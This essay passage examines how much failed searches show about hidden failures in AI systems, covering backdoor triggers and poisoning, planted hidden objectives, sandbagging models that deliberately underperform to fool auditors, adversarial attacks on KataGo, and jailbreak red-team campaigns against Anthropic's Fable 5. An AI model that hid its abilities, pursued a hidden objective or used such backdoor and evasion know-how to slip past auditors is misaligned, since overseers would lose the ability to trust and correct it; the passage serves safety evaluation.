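A trigger only a few tokens long can be too long to find by trying every string in turn. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible strings of four tokens and 10^25 of five. A search of 2^71 cases, the size of the Collatz check, would cover all the four-token strings but only about 1 in 4,200 of the five-token strings.

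Testing a prompt also takes far more computation than checking a number for Collatz. At a million prompts a second, trying every two-token string would take under three hours, every three-token string 32 years and every four-token string about 3 million years. If a trigger works wherever it appears, a single 1,000-token prompt can test 997 four-token strings. This reduces the work by a factor of only about 1,000, while each extra token in the trigger multiplies it by 100,000.

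### Why length is a poor measure of difficulty

These counts assume that the searcher gets no feedback or help. A lock with five dials, each with 100,000 positions, could take 10^25 tries to open if nothing happens until all five dials are right. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, 500,000 tries are enough.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the probability of a given output. Gradients can guide the search for a trigger as long as a partly correct trigger has some effect. A hint can help even more. Someone who knows the trigger is a date between 2000 and 2099 has only 36,525 dates to try, and whoever planted it needs one attempt.

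Some methods don't search through prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on a model's weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary, without running the model, and puts one of the trigger's tokens first. With this kind of method, the length of the trigger hardly matters. But when the attacker had prepared for the method, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour, even if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it thoroughly with other methods.

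### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted together with its trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can evade every practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

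One version of the backdoor works for any model that sorts inputs into classes. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can submit inputs but can't look inside the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester make new ones.

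Another version withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. The dishonest firm follows the standard training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer, but not for language models.

For backdoors like these, d is practically zero for any search a tester could feasibly run, so a null result leaves the odds practically unchanged. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as forging signatures or finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, have no efficient solution. Those assumptions are unproved. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis before October 2026, people believe them partly because nobody has found a fast algorithm, so the proof that a tester's search must fail depends partly on other failed searches.

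The result also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary. Since training on those examples is enough to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, a defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

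But the defender in this theorem already has representative examples of the trigger. An investigator may have them after an attack, but a tester still looking for the first example does not.

### Short prompts for unlikely behaviour

Prompts can also bring out behaviour that nobody planted. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that, after any prompt, the bad source's average score is at most γ, a negative number.

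They also assume that the two sources are easy enough to tell apart. Each sentence from the bad source is more likely under that source than under the good one, and β is a lower limit on the average logarithm of this likelihood ratio. On these assumptions, there is a prompt that pulls the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

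The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds on that source by about e^β or more, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. They start at α and reach 1 to 1 after about log(1/α)/β sentences.

For the LLaMA family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20, so the bad source has a weight between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a prompt of two to eight sentences. Safety training that made the bad source a million times rarer, but left β unchanged, would lengthen the prompt by at most three sentences.

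An eight-sentence prompt might have 120 tokens, and there are 10^600 strings of that length. Nobody could find the jailbreak by trying them all, but the proof includes a method for constructing it, and that method also worked on a real model. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect jailbreaks to exist even after a long search has found none.

The strength of this reason depends on whether real models fit the theorem's assumptions. If training removes a behaviour completely, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks harmful answers. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the bad source from a model, so they estimated its properties from separately trained stand-ins. They studied traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from help with a cyberattack.

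### How little it takes to plant a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early experiment with planted triggers, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors that persisted through safety training. Other researchers later built an open version. It behaves normally unless a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment", in which case it repeats a hostile sentence. The search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the behaviour. A test that counted only failures would have recorded a null result, even though a person could treat those phrases as a strong hint about the trigger.

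An attacker can plant a trigger by controlling a small part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

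For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues also tested strings that resembled the trigger. In smaller experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, similar strings usually had no effect, so a tester could come close to the trigger and see nothing unusual. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly as the model trained on more clean text.

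### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it. Three teams found the objective. This suggests a detection rate of 75%, but with only four teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

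Auditors did much worse in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A team was given five models, two of which hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on some tests. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' internals, the team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly flagged the other three models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team caught the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

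The makers had given the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. Simple tests had mostly worked in an earlier practice game that involved little effort to deceive.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 copies of one model, planting each of 14 behaviours by four training methods. The behaviours included flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Claude Haiku had 16 attempts at each copy with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

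| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second model that writes many varied inputs (the best version) | 58.0% |

Extra access sometimes made the investigator perform worse. When it read the automated auditor's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

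The training method made a large difference too. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Both types had the same 14 behaviours in the same underlying model, so the gap came from how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviours.

These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. On one type of model, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts, but in 15 of 16 with the best tools.

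Five attempts with ordinary chat may therefore find much less than five independent searches would, because they tend to miss the same behaviours.

### The Go programs that lost to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report finding a failure in KataGo that nobody had planted. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

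Researchers trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into blunders that a person would avoid. In most of these, KataGo lets the adversary capture a large ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

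Years of ordinary play were therefore a poor search for this kind of failure. People who want to win or learn usually play good moves, and KataGo had trained against itself, so it rarely met an opponent that played like the adversary.

An earlier round of the same study shows that a program can win every game against one adversary and still lose to another. The researchers had first trained a different adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending games too soon, and then added a rule to prevent this. With the new rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against that adversary. By the rule of three, its chance of losing to that adversary was below 0.3%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

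Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences.

| Defence | Against attacks used in its training | Against other adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practise positions from the known attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 92% of games to a retrained one |
| Train through nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 90% of games to one and 81% to another |
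| Use a different type of network | No attacks in training | Still lost to the same kind of attack |

The attacks took much less computation than the defences. Retraining the adversary that beat the first defence took 8% of the computation used for that defence, and the two adversaries that beat the second took 26% and 5%. The defences helped somewhat when KataGo searched further ahead. The adversary that won 90% of games won only 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

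KataGo remains stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a series against it with a two-stone head start (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026) and won 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark fits what Tseng and colleagues found, though it was not a test of current networks.

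### What a positive control measures

The share of positive controls in which a search finds the planted failure estimates d. For an expert campaign, this share is q₁ in Kaur's formula. Tests on clean models give q₀, the search's false-alarm rate f, so the likelihood ratio of a null result is (1 − d)/(1 − f).

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner for one type of backdoor flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With d = 0.88 and f = 0, a null result would lower the probability of such a backdoor from 50% to 11%. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that f is zero. It could be as high as 21%, and a null result would then lower the probability only to 13%.

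The same calculation shows how much the other detection rates matter. It assumes no false alarms and starts at 50%:

| Search | d | Probability of a failure after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best tool in AuditBench, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 12% |
| Teams in the game run by Marks and colleagues | 75% | 20% |
| Best tool in AuditBench, all models | 58.0% | 30% |
| Ordinary chat in AuditBench, all models | 35.5% | 39% |
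| Average tool in AuditBench, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 44% |

The AuditBench rows are probably too favourable. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it always submitted ten guesses. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and somebody would have to check all ten. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might find more.

A more serious objection is that planted failures may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that theirs may be too easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces that gradually acquiring the behaviour might not. Taylor and colleagues note that the people who built their models were trying to fool the auditors, which may have made the behaviour harder to find than one that arose by accident. But they also note that a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own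 goals might resist retraining better than theirs did.

Testers therefore cannot apply a single detection rate to a new model, but they can plant several kinds of failure and report the range of rates. If a natural failure is between the easiest and hardest rows of the table in difficulty, the probability that the model contains it after a null result is between 12% and 44%. The failure could also be harder to find than anything in the table, as the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues would be.

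Old systems provide another kind of control. The 2022 version of KataGo contains a serious failure that nobody planted and that people had missed through years of public use, so researchers can test whether a new search method would have found it. The method's designers would have to avoid using what is now publicly known about the failure, which is difficult. Such controls also include only failures that somebody eventually found, so they probably make search methods look more effective than they are.

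## Expert red-team campaigns that find no universal jailbreak

Researchers can plant a backdoor in a test model and count how often auditors find it, but nobody plants a universal jailbreak in a model that the public will use. Developers instead pay skilled people to attack the real system, then report how long the attackers tried. Anthropic has published results of this kind for two sets of safeguards, and in both cases further developments followed within months.

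### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, with the forbidden part mostly about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. To win, they needed a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

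The prototype was impractical because it refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a demonstration of the new system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By the company's estimate, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a nearly universal one.

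The second result doesn't show that the first was wrong. The two campaigns attacked different systems, and the later system was deliberately less strict. Even if the systems had been identical, the results would be consistent. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 3,000 hours 44% of the time.

The rule of three applies to hours as well as prompts. If 3,000 hours of searching produce no universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. The results of the public challenge were consistent with that limit. Taking the earlier null result to mean that no universal jailbreak existed would have been badly misleading about the system that Anthropic built next.

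### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, but released Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. The company reported that the 1,000-hour bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, and that outside red-teaming organisations had not found one on long tasks either. One partner sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

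According to the same announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. This near miss may be more informative than the 1,000 hours, because the specialists had so little time. A count of completed jailbreaks would have left it out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

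Outsiders reported jailbreaks within days. According to SecurityWeek, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Screenshots can't settle that disagreement, because somebody would have to check whether the answers helped with anything dangerous and whether the same method worked on other requests.

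Two larger tests also found failures. The security firm 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, and called 11 a minimum because the suspension had cut its testing short. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models recheck every apparent success. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both resisted most of the attacks, but some succeeded, mainly those that adapted to the model's earlier answers. These results don't conflict with the partner's count of zero, because that count came from single messages about cyberattacks.

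### The directive of 12 June

The US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend both models. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

Anthropic says the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The government's reasoning is therefore known mostly from press reports. According to CyberScoop, officials were alarmed that Amazon and another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. They concluded that if researchers in the United States could do it, foreign adversaries could too. Officials also reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could circumvent, which The Decoder said might be impossible.

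There is a reasonable case for suspending the model first and investigating afterwards. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. If they failed broadly, anyone with an account could have used Mythos 5's abilities, and nobody could have undone what attackers did during the investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death". Outsiders had also got past the safeguards in three days, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. An official who did not yet know how broadly Amazon's method worked had some reason to doubt what that testing had shown.

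Anthropic replied that it had seen the method used to identify only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued that no developer's safeguards are perfect, so requiring a model's withdrawal over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It planned to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to watch for the ones that got through, which is why it kept customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

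More than 100 security experts and executives took Anthropic's side in an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws in software, but that several other models could do the same. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. That phrase goes further than the evidence, which gave the experts good grounds for calling the reported bypass minor but didn't show that no worse one existed.

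In much of the dispute, the parties were addressing different questions. The officials' reported demand was about whether any jailbreak existed, so no amount of red-teaming could have satisfied it. Anthropic's claim was about the effort involved in looking for one. The experts were mostly writing about harm, meaning what an attacker would gain from this bypass.

Both sides needed to know how much a narrow jailbreak raises the probability that a universal one exists. If nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, whether or not it also has a universal one, finding another barely changes that probability. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and bounty participants had found two in Fable 5 before the launch. So Amazon's report was weak evidence of a universal jailbreak, and the record of earlier models was a much better reason to expect one.

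### The return of Fable 5 and the later tests

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed that the export controls had ended and described two weeks of work with Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

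The government did not insist on perfect safeguards. Anthropic had added its new classifier against the Amazon technique, which also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon report gave more specific support. In one case the researchers had obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

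*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published on 29 July, compares four models. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand automated prompts and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Against Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

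FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from the test. The result is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to break than Grok 4.5 with these tools, but weaker evidence about what a determined specialist would need.

Also in July, an independent researcher and collaborators from the CERT group at the Software Engineering Institute described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported the researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked and that the company had not answered emails about it. This remains a claim, and to establish a universal jailbreak, somebody else would have to run the method on a stated version of the model, across a wide range of forbidden tasks,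 and check that the answers were useful to an attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a different claim from the one in June. In the draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, severity depends on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily it becomes a working attack and how easily others could obtain it. A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work and stayed secret would get the lowest score for the last factor, so it might not count as critical. The new wording therefore doesn't imply that testers found no universal jailbreak.

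Anthropic also changed what the safeguards are meant to block. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would no longer count as a bypass. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the UK institute, which had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, did not get to test the new model before its release. The null result for Fable 5.1 therefore includes no attempts by the testers with perhaps the best record.

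Fable 5.2 followed in November. Tests of the two earlier versions are only indirect evidence about it.

### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. Testers found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards they attacked. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, studies universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably produce accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a dangerous project would need. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he reports a 100% success rate against the leading models.

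The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, this took them about 10 minutes in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. A table listing only which models the institute could break would not show this difference. But the comparison covers only two models, and the report warns that safeguards vary a lot between models, so it doesn't show that the whole industry improved 40-fold.

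This record makes any null result from the institute unusually valuable, because a team that has broken every earlier system has shown, much as a positive control would, that it can find this kind of failure. If the same people spent 100 hours on a new model and found nothing, the model would clearly be harder for them to break than the one that took 7 hours. A short test can't show this. The institute's public result for Fable 5 in 2026 is partial progress in a short test, and on 30 June Anthropic still knew of no completed universal jailbreak from anyone.

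The record is also a reason to expect that any new model has a universal jailbreak, so a campaign that finds none will mostly raise the estimate of how long it takes to find one.

### What hours and dollars measure

A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak supports only a lower bound on the time needed to find one, just as a drug trial gives only a lower bound on survival for patients who are still alive when it ends. So people with similar skill, access and tools will probably not find a universal jailbreak with much less effort than the testers spent.

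Even that bound is loose. The table assumes that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate. It gives the chance that a 3,000-hour campaign finds none, and the expected number found if people outside the campaign later spend 100,000 hours searching.

| True average hours per find | Chance of no find in 3,000 hours | Expected finds in 100,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.2% | 200 |
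| 1,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 3,700 | 44% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 1 |

The campaign is good evidence against the first row but barely distinguishes between the last two. Yet people would probably find several universal jailbreaks for a model in the fourth row once enough of them attacked it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and if one in a thousand of 100 million users spent an hour attacking it, that would come to 100,000 hours. Casual attackers are less skilled than red-teamers, so they would find fewer jailbreaks than the table suggests, but not all attackers are casual.

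A large total of hours can also come from many short searches. The 183 people in the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty averaged about 16 hours each, and the 339 in the public challenge about 11. If one person needs to build up insight over 200 hours to find a jailbreak, a thousand people who spend 10 hours each may all miss it. Because an expert's later attempts build on earlier ones, an expert campaign is closer to a single trial than to thousands.

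Skill makes an even larger difference. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 4,508 red-teamers, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them, about 26%, broke anything. These were ordinary breaks, not universal ones. Even the model that was hardest to break was broken on 0.3% of attempts, yet three in four participants would have reported a null result. If the probability that any of the models could be broken started at 50%, a null report from one randomly chosen participant would lower it only to 42%.

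A price in dollars makes different attacks comparable, but it depends on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI estimated that an attack with its own toolkit would cost $14,000. That excludes the cost of hiring an expert, who might need much less computing. $14,000 is also not a large sum for a criminal group or a government. A determined organisation could match the 3,000 hours of the first bounty too, with ten people working full time for seven and a half weeks.

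Both measures cover the effort of finding a jailbreak, which is needed only once. If the finder publishes the method, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects a model only if few people are willing to put in the effort, or if the developer notices a jailbreak quickly. Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch jailbreaks quickly, but a red-team campaign against the classifiers alone doesn't test the monitoring.

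### Why the result expires

Unlike a correct Collatz check, which stays valid, a red-team result applies to one version of a system and the attackers at the time, and both can change within weeks.

Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards as well as its cyber classifier. On 7 August, nine days after FAR.AI published its results, it loosened the biology safeguards to stop them from blocking harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology conversations handed to a weaker model by about 85%. The protection against dangerous questions may have stayed just as good, but FAR.AI had tested the earlier safeguards, so its biology result no longer directly covered the model that people were using. Tightening safeguards can also cause this problem, because a new classifier may have gaps that the old one didn't. Fable 5.1 replaced the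 model itself in September.

Attackers change as well. They read each other's work and gain access to better AI models, which can help write and test attacks. The UK institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete unaided doubles about every eight months. Nobody has shown that skill at jailbreaking improves at that pace. If the cost of finding a jailbreak halved that often, FAR.AI's $14,000 would fall to $3,500 in 16 months, even if the model stayed the same.

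A single new idea can reduce the effort a search takes much faster than steady progress does. This happened in mathematics when Kim and Nguyen's half-day computation succeeded where years of tables had failed. Past effort gives little protection against such an idea.

The harm from a given jailbreak can shrink over the same period. Anthropic's severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. It scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A later report of no critical jailbreak could therefore reflect better public tools rather than stronger safeguards.

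### What a campaign report should state

The total number of hours is one of the least useful figures when it appears alone. To weigh a null result, a reader needs to know at least:

- which version of the model and safeguards the testers attacked, on what dates, and what the developer has changed since
- how many people or teams worked separately, how long the most persistent of them spent, and whether they have broken comparable systems before
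- what access and tools they had, including whether they could see why an attempt failed and whether they could keep going after the developer would have banned an ordinary user
- what would have counted as a universal jailbreak, and who judged the answers
- what they found short of that, and whether they stopped because they had run out of ideas or out of time.

A stricter definition of a universal jailbreak makes a null result easier to get. Anthropic's launch announcement defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were not there. FAR.AI required success on more than three-quarters of the requests in one domain. A method that worked on 80% of cyber requests would count for FAR.AI, but Anthropic could reasonably say it didn't meet the launch definition.

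A red-team campaign can give a misleading estimate of how hard a model is to break if testers and real attackers work under different conditions. If testers can retry for weeks on the same account while real attackers lose theirs after a few suspicious messages, the model will look easier to break than it is in practice. It will look harder to break if attackers have better tools than the testers, or cooperate while the testers work alone.

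Anthropic's public statements about Fable 5 include some of the items on this list: the dates, the definition, the bounty's hours and the UK institute's partial success. But the figure of thousands of hours combines the work of two governments, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, and it isn't broken down by the testers' expertise or by how long each person worked.
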